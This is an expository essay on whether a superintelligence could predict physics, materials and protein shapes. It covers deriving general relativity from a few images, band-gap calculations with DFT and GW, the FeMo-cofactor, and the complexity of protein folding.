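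But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing useful with its lens cap on. If two theories predict the same pixels, extra frames never change the ratio between their probabilities, so the shorter one keeps its original advantage. A complete hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the apple and the light travelling between them, which takes far more bits than the law of gravity. The pictures in titotal's post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

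No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. That would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide questions of this kind in general. A superintelligence could only approximate it, and it couldn't do that by trying every program, since there are 2⁶⁰⁰ programs of just 600 bits.

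Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would invent general relativity as a hypothesis, which requires only imagination and mathematics. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and titotal's spaceship is close to Einstein's starting idea that acceleration feels just like gravity. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think these theories likely to be true, which would require evidence that three frames don't contain. So Yudkowsky's literal claim may be correct, but the AI could do very little with the theory when an enormous number of others fit the frames equally well.

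Physicists also lack an experiment that could choose between theories of quantum gravity, which attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Science 2.0 notes that they already have several candidates, including string theory. AI can add more. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a new theory of gravity in empty space after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. The theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, so ordinary measurements of gravity could not distinguish it from Einstein's.

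### Training AI on old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test that gives the AI much more information. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since built models from historical texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, reports that the results so far fall far short of Einstein's.

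Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla then described to it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

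The model was very small. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was built on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text, according to its description. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 billion tokens were collected for a model whose cutoff suits Hassabis's test better. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's by the usual methods.

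Later knowledge also gets into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on text from before 1931. Talkie still learned about the Second World War and the United Nations, because some old books have newer prefaces and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Its 1930 cutoff is also too late for the relativity test.

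Testing a modern model instead is difficult because telling it to pretend that the year is 1911 does not reliably remove what it knows, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Another approach is to disguise the physics. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, mostly from the history of science, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the real names, but only 48 per cent with the names replaced, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoids the problem by using invented worlds with their own physics.

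Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues hoped an AI model could work out the law of gravity, a simpler problem than relativity. They gave it simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned some real patterns but produced a different, incorrect law for each system. A model can therefore predict orbits well without finding the rule it would need to predict new ones.

General relativity is an especially hard case because so little data pointed to it. Mercury's orbit was the only known failure of Newton's theory, and astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that an AI seeking the most compact description of the data might well have added the planet too. Einstein started from a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted directly across empty space, while electricity and magnetism worked through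 fields. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with them itself. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes this limit as still debated, since laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions from AI-generated hypotheses.

Einstein's example gives Yudkowsky some support, because most of the evidence for general relativity came after the theory. But Einstein started from Maxwell's equations and special relativity, which rested on decades of careful experiments, and a webcam video of a falling apple could not replace those experiments. The failures of the historical models are weak evidence about superintelligence because the models are so small. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in physics, is more relevant because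 it covers the strongest systems. It lists no AI discovery that introduced a new mathematical framework for physics, as relativity did.

Physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern ordinary matter on Earth, so for most purposes a superintelligence would not need to discover new ones. The gaps are mostly in extreme conditions, such as the inside of a black hole.

### The present state

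A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, each with three atoms. If atoms were tiny balls that obeyed Newton's laws, describing each would take three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, or about 6 × 10²⁶ numbers for the litre. Storing them at eight bytes each would take nearly 5 × 10²⁷ bytes. The market research firm IDC estimated that all the storage devices in the world could hold just under 7 × 10²¹ bytes in 2020. Even if that figure has grown tenfold since, the world's storage devices could hold this description for less than a third of a drop of water. Atoms also obey quantum mechanics, and a full quantum description generally takes exponentially more numbers.

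Better technology could reduce the practical problem of storage, but measurement is a more basic problem. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a theorem of quantum mechanics, sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum. If the demon knew where a water molecule was to within a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, the molecule's speed in any direction would be uncertain by at least 18 metres per second, about 3 per cent of its typical speed at room temperature. In chaotic systems, such errors soon grow large enough to see.

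The speed of light sets another limit. Light from anywhere within a light year can reach a room within a year, so anything in that region could affect what happens in the room a year from now. An exact forecast would need data from the whole region today, but data from its edge takes a year to arrive, too late to be useful. In practice almost nothing that far away affects the room, so this matters only for someone who wants the demon's perfect certainty. Both are limits on information, and greater intelligence would not remove them.

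### The computation

Physics also restricts how much any computer can calculate. The best-known bounds are these:

| Bound | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer (1961), energy | At least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature | Follows from the second law of thermodynamics |
| Bremermann (1962), speed | At most 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | Rough argument from E = mc² and quantum mechanics |
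| Lloyd (2000), speed | At most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second per kilogram | A theorem about how fast quantum states can change, plus assumptions about what counts as an operation |
| Lloyd (2000), memory | About 10³¹ bits for a kilogram of matter in a litre of space | Estimate from thermodynamics |

Rolf Landauer's bound arises because a bit can be 0 or 1 before the computer erases it, but has only one possible value afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the computer must release heat, which increases the number of possible states of its surroundings.

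Simulations of molecules typically move forward a millionth of a billionth of a second per step. If a simulation of the litre of water did this and overwrote every number once per step, simulating one second would erase about 4 × 10⁴³ bits. At Landauer's minimum, this would take about 10²³ joules, or some 180 years of humanity's present energy use, not counting the energy needed to calculate the forces. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid this energy use by never erasing anything and running its steps backwards to clear its memory, but nobody has built a large computer that works this way.

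Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, applied similar reasoning to the whole Earth in 2025. A bound due to Jacob Bekenstein implies that the Earth can contain at most about 10⁷⁵ bits of information, given its size and mass. At Landauer's limit and the temperature of deep space, overwriting each of those bits once would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of roughly 140,000 Suns. That figure is for simulating the Earth down to the smallest scales that physics allows. Simulating only its atoms would take far fewer bits, perhaps 5 × 10⁵², but overwriting those once at room temperature would still take the Sun's entire output for about four days. With that power supply and the same step length as for the water, one simulated second would take hundreds of times the age of the universe.

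Seth Lloyd's figures describe a computer that has turned all its matter into energy and runs at around half a billion degrees. A modern AI chip does about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so Lloyd's bound leaves room for improvement by a factor of more than 10³⁰. The bound may not be final. In 2017 Stephen Jordan described theoretical quantum systems that compute arbitrarily fast on a fixed amount of energy, and concluded that a firm speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how quickly signals travel.

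A simpler counting argument rules out simulating the entire universe from inside it, however good the hardware. A computer has a limited number of possible states, and the universe that contains it has more, because everything outside the computer can vary too. The computer would therefore have to represent some different states of the universe identically.

### Questions that no predictor can answer

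In a related result, the physicist David Wolpert proved that no device, even a computer with unlimited speed and memory, can correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it, whatever that universe's laws are. Suppose someone asks a predictor whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. The proof resembles the one that separates P from EXPTIME.

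Wolpert also showed that two independent devices cannot both be perfect predictors of each other. If A has to predict whether B will answer "yes", and B has to predict whether A will answer "no", at least one of them must be wrong. So a universe could contain at most one demon, and even that one could not know everything. These theorems require only that there be one question the machine can't answer correctly, so they don't prevent it from predicting eclipses or the strength of a bridge.

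Other theorems show that no algorithm can answer certain physical questions in every case. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a moving particle whose path imitates a computer, with the digits of its position serving as the memory. Predicting whether the particle ever reaches a certain region would mean predicting whether the program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf extended the idea to whether a quantum material has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb it from its lowest-energy state. They designed artificial materials in which the answer depends on whether a program stops, so no algorithm can determine whether a gap exists for every material.

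Both results rely on something infinite, since Moore's particle needs a position with unlimited digits and the materials have to be infinitely large. For a finite block and a finite time, a computer can always find the answer, given enough steps. A superintelligence working with real materials would therefore be limited by the amount of computation needed, and undecidability would not add a separate barrier.

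In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues more broadly that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do with much less work than following them step by step. Part of this is provable. Some very simple rules can efficiently simulate any computer program, and the theorem that P differs from EXPTIME implies that no method can always jump exponentially far ahead of them. Wolfram goes further with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds roughly that all systems with complicated behaviour perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, an AI would have no general advantage over the system it was trying to predict. The principle is a conjecture, and much of nature might be easier to predict than it suggests.

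Wolfram tested a neural network on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour based on their neighbours' colours. The network had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples. It continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. Such a small network is poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do, though the result is what one would expect from irreducibility.

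But Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that take little effort to predict. Much of science consists of finding them.

### Leaving out the detail

A coarse-grained model drops most of the detail in a system and keeps the few quantities that matter. To predict when a litre of water at 20°C will boil in a 2-kilowatt kettle, you need only the amount of water, its temperature, its heat capacity and the kettle's power. If no heat escapes, it takes a little under three minutes. Knowing the 6 × 10²⁶ numbers that describe the atoms would barely improve the prediction.

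This works because random differences between molecules cancel out. The typical error in an average over N independent molecules shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and for a litre of water it is about two parts in ten trillion. Astronomers can similarly treat a planet as a single point for most purposes, because its mountains and oceans hardly affect its orbit. People can sometimes make predictions without knowing the underlying laws. Shalyt and colleagues compare recent AI systems that forecast accurately without explicit equations to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that predicted eclipses from repeating cycles long before anyone had a theory of gravity.

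Coarse-graining fails when the details it drops affect the answer. The average that gives the water's temperature cannot be used to predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute. In a chaotic system, a coarse-grained model works only for a limited time. A superintelligence might find better coarse-grained models than humans have, but it could not use them to recover information that nobody measured.

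Hardly any arguments depend on simulating everything. Even Bostrom's 2003 argument that we might be living in a computer simulation assumes that the simulators would leave out most microscopic detail and fill it in when somebody looked. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, far fewer than Lloyd's bound allows a kilogram of matter to perform in a second. Vazza disputes that leaving out detail would reduce the computation enough, because even a low-resolution simulation of Earth would have to match the results of experiments on high-energy particles.

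The feats credited to superintelligence require even less. Yudkowsky's AI has to know how certain proteins fold and fit together, but it can ignore nearly everything else on the planet. Bostrom's strategist has to judge what governments and companies will probably do, without tracking the atoms in anyone's brain. No machine inside the universe can be Laplace's demon, but that does not settle whether these narrower predictions are possible.

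## Computing the properties of materials from quantum mechanics

Predicting how one material behaves is a much narrower task than simulating the world. Whether a crystal conducts electricity, what colour it is and how strongly it holds together all depend on its electrons. Physicists have known the laws governing electrons for about a century. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) quotes Paul Dirac's 1929 complaint that these laws lead to "equations that are too complex to be solved".

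### The equation

The time-independent Schrödinger equation fits on one line:

Ĥψ = Eψ

The wavefunction, ψ, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the squared size of that number gives the arrangement's probability. E is the energy. Ĥ, the Hamiltonian, specifies what contributes to the energy. For electrons around fixed nuclei, in suitable units, it is

Ĥ = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ V(rᵢ) + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

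where the three sums represent the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. The main task is usually to find the ground state, the solution with the lowest energy.

Without the repulsion, a computer could solve the equation for one electron at a time. The repulsion makes the likely position of each electron depend on the positions of all the others, so the wavefunction must have a value for every combination of positions. On a grid with K points along each dimension, one electron has K³ possible positions, two have K⁶ combinations and N electrons have K^(3N). One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With only 10 points per dimension, their wavefunction has 10⁸⁴ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so many entries repeat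 others, but more than 10⁵⁰ remain without the repeats.

### Replacing the wavefunction with a density

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this growth by working with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the ground state determines its energy.

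*Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) explains that only the attraction to the nuclei changes from one material to another. The rest of the energy comes from the universal functional, a rule that takes any electron density and returns the lowest energy of electron motion and repulsion compatible with it. The rule exists, but nobody has a practical formula for it. Kohn and Lu Sham found a way to calculate most of this energy directly, which leaves a smaller unknown part called the exchange-correlation energy. A DFT program approximates this part and treats each electron as moving alone in an average field. It calculates the resulting density, updates the field, and repeats until the density and field agree.

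The simplest guess is the local density approximation (LDA). It assigns each point the exchange-correlation energy of a uniform electron gas with the same density. The computing time for an LDA calculation grows roughly as N³.

### What theorists have proved

Some of these tasks are probably too hard even for quantum computers. The complexity class QMA, the quantum analogue of NP, contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a quantum computer can check efficiently if given a suitable quantum state. One example is whether a system has any state with an energy below a given threshold, since a quantum computer given such a state could measure its energy. Alexei Kitaev proved that, for general systems of interacting quantum particles, this problem is as hard as any in QMA. Most theorists therefore expect that no efficient algorithm, on any kind of computer, can find the ground-state energy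 (the lowest possible energy) of every such system, though this, like P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

General systems can include interactions that no real material has. Schuch and Verstraete (2007) studied a case closer to chemistry in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, and proved that the universal functional is QMA-hard to calculate. They considered electrons on a lattice where the magnetic field at each site can be set separately, and showed how to encode any problem in QMA in those fields. With a fast program for the universal functional, an ordinary computer could find the lattice's energy and so solve the encoded problem. The proof requires an accuracy that becomes stricter as the number of electrons grows, and Schuch and Verstraete point out that chemists can usually manage with much less accuracy.

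O'Gorman and colleagues did without the magnetic fields and encoded the hard problem in the basis, the fixed set of single-electron functions from which a program builds the wavefunction. Chemists choose a basis to suit their molecule, but this one is artificial, and the construction contains no nuclei. Nobody knows whether the problem is still hard for ordinary nuclei with no restriction on the basis, and even a proof that it is would apply only to the worst case. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) compares such results to a wall at an unknown distance from everyday problems.

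Following a quantum system forward in time is easier than finding its ground state. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can simulate a system's change over time efficiently if each interaction involves only a few particles. The computer divides the time into short steps and applies the interactions one after another in each step. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general on an ordinary computer.

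### Why nature does not solve the hard cases

Many crystals reach their ground state simply by cooling, but this doesn't show that ground states are easy to find in general. *Local minima in quantum systems* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that physicists widely believe a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any natural process, including cooling. If so, cooling can't efficiently find a ground state that is too hard for a quantum computer to find.

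In the hard cases, a cooling material gets stuck in a local minimum, a state that small disturbances can't shift to one of lower energy. This happens to spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms conflict. Their ground states never appear in experiments, so nobody needs to calculate them to predict what a real spin glass will do. Diamond is a more familiar local minimum. At ordinary pressure, the same carbon atoms would have slightly less energy as graphite, but diamonds last for billions of years.

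Predicting a local minimum can also be hard. Chen and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can always find one efficiently by imitating how materials cool, and that no efficient method for ordinary computers works in every case if quantum computers are more powerful. Some materials may therefore settle into states that a superintelligence running on ordinary chips could not calculate. It could still build a quantum computer, or make the material and measure it.

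### The band-gap example

In 2023 titotal asked how long a computer would need to find the band gap of any material to within 1 per cent, given its crystal structure. The band gap is the minimum energy needed to free an electron to move through the crystal. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) and diamond about 5.5 eV.

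titotal compared LDA with a more accurate method called GW. The G describes how an extra electron would travel through the material. The W is the repulsion between two electrons after the others have shifted and partly cancelled it. In its conventional form, GW has a cost that grows as N⁴. titotal supposed that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that the two methods differ only in their growth rates:

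| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, yet the larger GW calculations are hopeless at these rates.

The results were not accurate enough either. In the 2006 comparison that titotal used, LDA often underestimated the band gap by a factor of two or more. A quick version of GW was sometimes wrong by over 20 per cent. The full version was exactly right for some materials but was off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that nobody could guarantee 1 per cent accuracy with the techniques of 2023.

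### Cheaper calculations

The 19,000-year figure was already out of date when titotal wrote. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a GW calculation, published in 2018, on crystals with up to 10,976 electrons. The calculation took less than 2,000 core hours, or about 16 hours on 128 cores.

Conventional GW adds up contributions from an enormous number of pairs of electron states. Stochastic GW needs less computation because it estimates the total from random mixtures of those states, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a sample. The number of samples needed does not increase with the size of the material, so the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than N. Thomas and colleagues also describe less random versions, for which the amount of computation grows as N³ log N and N^2.4.

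Their own program, which runs on graphics processors, handled a cluster of 10,001 silicon and hydrogen atoms with 35,144 electrons. It calculated the gap between two energy levels, taking about 45 minutes per level on 1,024 processors. Sampling left a random error of nearly 3 per cent in the gap. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1 per cent would take about seven times as many samples.

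Small calculations no longer need a supercomputer. *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) reports a complete calculation for an atomically thin semiconductor in about 24 hours on a laptop with 192 gigabytes of memory. With those settings, the band gaps agreed with those from established GW programs to within 0.07 eV on average.

In *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict GW results from atomic positions alone. Its errors for diamond and gallium phosphide were a few thousandths of an electronvolt, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms. But these errors are measured against GW results, so any difference between GW and the real material remains.

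### The remaining errors

Accuracy has improved much less than computational efficiency. In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared band gaps predicted by several methods with measured values. On 94 materials for which every method gave a result, the best version of GW had an average error of 0.29 eV, or 21 per cent. Two leading density functionals, mBJ and HSE06, had average errors of 0.58 and 0.82 eV.

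For silicon, 1 per cent of the gap is about 0.01 eV. The numerical settings in the more advanced GW calculations alone allowed errors of up to 0.1 eV. Even so, the whole project used several million processor hours, and the team limited these calculations to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. The most accurate method produced results for 101 of the 171 materials they tried. Most of the other 70 needed too much memory or time.

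Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the measurements. Großmann and colleagues found their best method accurate enough to identify experimental values that were probably wrong. Some also arises because most calculations hold the atoms still. Real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers diamond's gap by a few tenths of an electronvolt and could explain much of the 8 per cent error in titotal's comparison. Gong and colleagues used their network to estimate this effect in crystals of thousands of atoms, where repeated GW calculations would take too much computation.

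Missing information also limits these calculations. As titotal points out, nobody could calculate the precise band gap of an unspecified block of silicon, even with an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation. The band gap depends on the block's impurities, temperature and pressure, and on whether its atoms form a regular crystal.

### Learned functionals and wavefunctions

In 2023 most machine learning in this field imitated DFT, so it could make calculations faster but not more accurate. titotal acknowledged that a better exchange-correlation term might change this. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that supplies this term. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most calculated with slower but more accurate wavefunction methods.

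On a standard set of chemical tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), compared with 3.2 for the best conventional functional tested. The compute required grows with system size N as N³ for Skala and N⁴ for the conventional functional. Training on more varied data also reduced Skala's errors without increasing the compute needed for each calculation.

Chemists usually aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol, because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Skala's average error on one set of reaction barriers is 1.75 kcal/mol. An error of that size would make a predicted reaction rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of about 20.

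Skala's training data contained only atoms and molecules, so solids are a good test of whether it generalizes. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) used Skala to calculate the band gaps of 15 solids, with an average error of 0.43 eV. LDA's average error on the same solids was 1.41 eV, and HSE, a functional that requires more computation, did about as well as Skala. But the atomic spacings calculated with Skala for ten crystals were all too small, by nearly 2 per cent on average.

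Machine-learned force fields leave out the electrons and predict the forces on the atoms directly. This lets them simulate the motion of far more atoms than DFT can, but they don't give band gaps. Luise and colleagues note that force fields trained on DFT results inherit DFT's errors.

Neural networks can also represent the wavefunction itself. The program adjusts the network to lower the wavefunction's energy. No wavefunction can have less energy than the true ground state, so the program needs no examples of correct answers. *Neural network backflow for ab-initio solid calculations* (2026) applies this method to graphene and silicon and reports better accuracy than conventional methods. Its models of these materials are still tiny, with 8 electrons in 32 possible states. The electrons can be arranged in about 10.5 million ways, few enough that an ordinary computer can solve the problem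 exactly.

### The FeMo-cofactor and quantum computers

Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom. Because the cluster has many unpaired electrons, some researchers suggested that only a quantum computer could calculate its ground-state energy, and the calculation became a standard test problem for quantum algorithms. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, each of which can hold two, so there are more than 10³⁵ possible arrangements.

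In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy with ordinary computers. They realised that the low-energy states were mostly simple, and that the difficulty was choosing among the many of them. They started from 78,750 guesses about how the electrons' spins and charges were arranged, used a method that needed little computation to select 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to the best of those.

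Two very different methods then gave nearly the same energy. Coupled cluster theory adds corrections to a simple starting state, while the density matrix renormalisation group compresses the wavefunction by discarding its least important correlations. The final estimate had an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol, but this figure relies on extrapolating a trend without a formal theory to justify it. The lowest energy that the second method reached directly was almost 9 kcal/mol above the final estimate.

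The compression method took about 2.8 million core hours. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the Frontier supercomputer, running at its full theoretical speed, could do the same work in 46 seconds. Frontier would need about 23 hours to come within 1 kcal/mol of the estimated energy without extrapolating. A recent estimate for a hypothetical quantum computer is 8.6 hours. These estimates ignore practical overheads, and both classical and quantum algorithms are still improving.

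A quantum computer would find the energy by simulating how the electrons evolve in time and measuring how quickly the wavefunction's phase rotates. This works well only if the computer starts in a state reasonably close to the ground state. QMA-hardness could still make such a state hard to find, but the simple states that Zhai and colleagues identified would make this much easier for the FeMo-cofactor.

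The solved model simplifies the real enzyme by leaving out many orbitals and the movement of the surrounding protein. Knowing the energy of one resting state is also not enough to explain how the reaction works. Zhai and colleagues think versions of their method that need less computation may be good enough to study the reaction in more realistic models.

### Could a cleverer approximation exist?

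A common reply to titotal's example is that a superintelligence would find better approximations than physicists have. titotal answers that we can't assume this, because how accurate an answer can be after a given amount of computation is a mathematical question, and nothing guarantees that a fast and accurate method exists. Several readers of the post objected that we can't assume a superintelligence would fail to find better approximations either. One asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work.

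The readers have the better case on computing time. An expert in the field based an example on an algorithm that would supposedly take 19,000 years, when human researchers had already found a different one that takes less than a day. That is a good reason to distrust any estimate of what a superintelligence could compute that simply extrapolates from the usual method. But titotal's accuracy target of 1 per cent for every material is still out of reach. Learned approximations such as Skala can improve on human ones, but Skala's gains are modest and less reliable for solids than for molecules.

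The complexity results do not settle the argument, because they leave open whether ordinary nuclei produce hard problems and they assume a precision that few applications need. A limit that applies to all approximations on ordinary computers may exist, but nobody has proved one for materials like titotal's. A large quantum computer might not be subject to such a limit.

titotal's test is also stricter than most real tasks, because it covers any material that somebody might choose. A superintelligence designing a device could choose the material itself and avoid those it could not calculate reliably. For a particular material it could also look for special structure, as Zhai and colleagues did with the FeMo-cofactor. It would probably predict many materials much better than physicists can now, even if it never found a method that worked for all of them.

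Rough predictions are useful when experiments follow. Researchers can use a quick calculation to reject 90 per cent of several thousand candidate materials, apply a more accurate one to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. A one-shot design has no laboratory stage to catch mistakes, and it usually depends on more than the band gap. It may also need the right electron mobility, or defects that form only rarely, and titotal suggests that such properties can be harder to calculate. If a design depended on five properties, and each prediction independently had a 90 per cent chance of being close enough, all five would be close enough only 59 per cent of the time.

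## Predicting how proteins fold

In 2014, Ramez Naam gave protein folding as one example of a problem that gets disproportionately harder as it grows. Six years later, an AI program could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. Most chains fold within seconds into one particular shape, the native state, which largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Christian Anfinsen with showing that, under the right conditions, the amino acid sequence contains the information needed to fix the shape. For such proteins, the difficulty lies in working out the shape from the sequence, not in missing information.

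### Levinthal's paradox

Suppose a protein chain has 100 amino acids and each can sit in three positions relative to its neighbours. The chain then has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, roughly 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe.

The number of shapes a protein could take depends on the assumptions. Encyclopedia.pub gives estimates from 2 to 100 positions per amino acid. Levinthal (1969), after whom the paradox is named, estimated that a theoretical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes and that a real one has time to try at most about 10⁸.

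Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. According to the explanation in *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, nearby amino acids form small stable pieces first, which leaves far fewer shapes for the rest of the chain to try. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed that very little guidance is enough for a protein to fold quickly. In a simple version of their model, each amino acid has one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong position adds 2kT of energy, where kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random thermal motion. Each wrong position is therefore e⁻², or 0.135, times as likely as the right one. The 3 in 3^100 becomes 1 + 2 × 0.135, or 1.27, and 1.27^100 is about 25 billion. At ten trillion tries a second, the chain finds its native state in a few milliseconds.

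The search time in this model still grows exponentially, so a chain of 300 amino acids would take tens of billions of years to fold. Real proteins of that size often consist of several domains, sections that fold more or less independently.

### What the hardness proofs assume

The model also assumes that the right position for each amino acid is the one its immediate surroundings favour. If the best overall shape depends on compromises between distant parts of the chain, finding it can be much harder.

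Complexity theorists studied protein folding using the hydrophilic-hydrophobic (H-P) model, which the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed as a drastic simplification. It has two kinds of amino acid, written as 1 if they avoid water and 0 if they do not. The chain lies on a square grid, with at most one amino acid at each point. A fold scores a point for every pair of 1s that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain. The model assumes that the native state is the fold with the highest score.

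In 1998 Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton independently proved the same for a three-dimensional grid. Crescenzi and colleagues called their result a more compelling version of Levinthal's paradox. Karplus (1997) had described an earlier complexity result as the "ultimate statement" of the paradox.

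The proof by Crescenzi and colleagues starts from the question of whether a route along the roads on a map can visit every town exactly once. It turns each town into a bundle of identical strips of 1s and 0s, each containing a kind of barcode. The barcodes of two towns differ in fewer places if a road joins the towns. In the best folds, the strips lie side by side in a large block, and every mismatch between neighbouring barcodes lowers the score. The score can reach a certain target only if the order of the bundles follows roads through the whole map. The proof then links the strips into a single chain with long runs of 0s.

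These chains are far longer than real proteins. By the paper's formulas, a map of ten towns produces strips with about 4 × 10⁸¹ beads in total, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The largest human protein, titin, has roughly 30,000 amino acids. The proof is still valid, because NP-hardness requires only that the length of the chain grow polynomially with the number of towns. A more efficient construction might produce shorter chains, but this one gives no reason to think that folding is hard to predict for chains of a few hundred amino acids.

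The theorem also concerns finding the exact best fold for any sequence. Crescenzi and colleagues note that it has little bearing on approximation. In 1995, William Hart and Sorin Istrail published a fast method that always finds a fold with at least three-eighths of the best score on a three-dimensional grid. That guarantee was not much use to biologists, since such a fold could look quite unlike the native state.

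A real protein does not have to reach its lowest-energy shape. In prion diseases, such as mad cow disease, a protein that normally stays in one shape switches to another and makes other copies do the same.

### Can nature solve NP-hard problems?

In 2013 Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on how quickly an AI could improve itself. One reader thought it should say more about complexity theory, because an AI's progress might depend on how fast it could solve NP-complete problems, which apparently include protein folding. Yudkowsky replied that nothing that has physically happened on Earth can have involved solving hard cases of an NP-hard problem. Cells fold proteins all the time, and evolution produced the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds them, so the cases that matter must be easier than the worst case.

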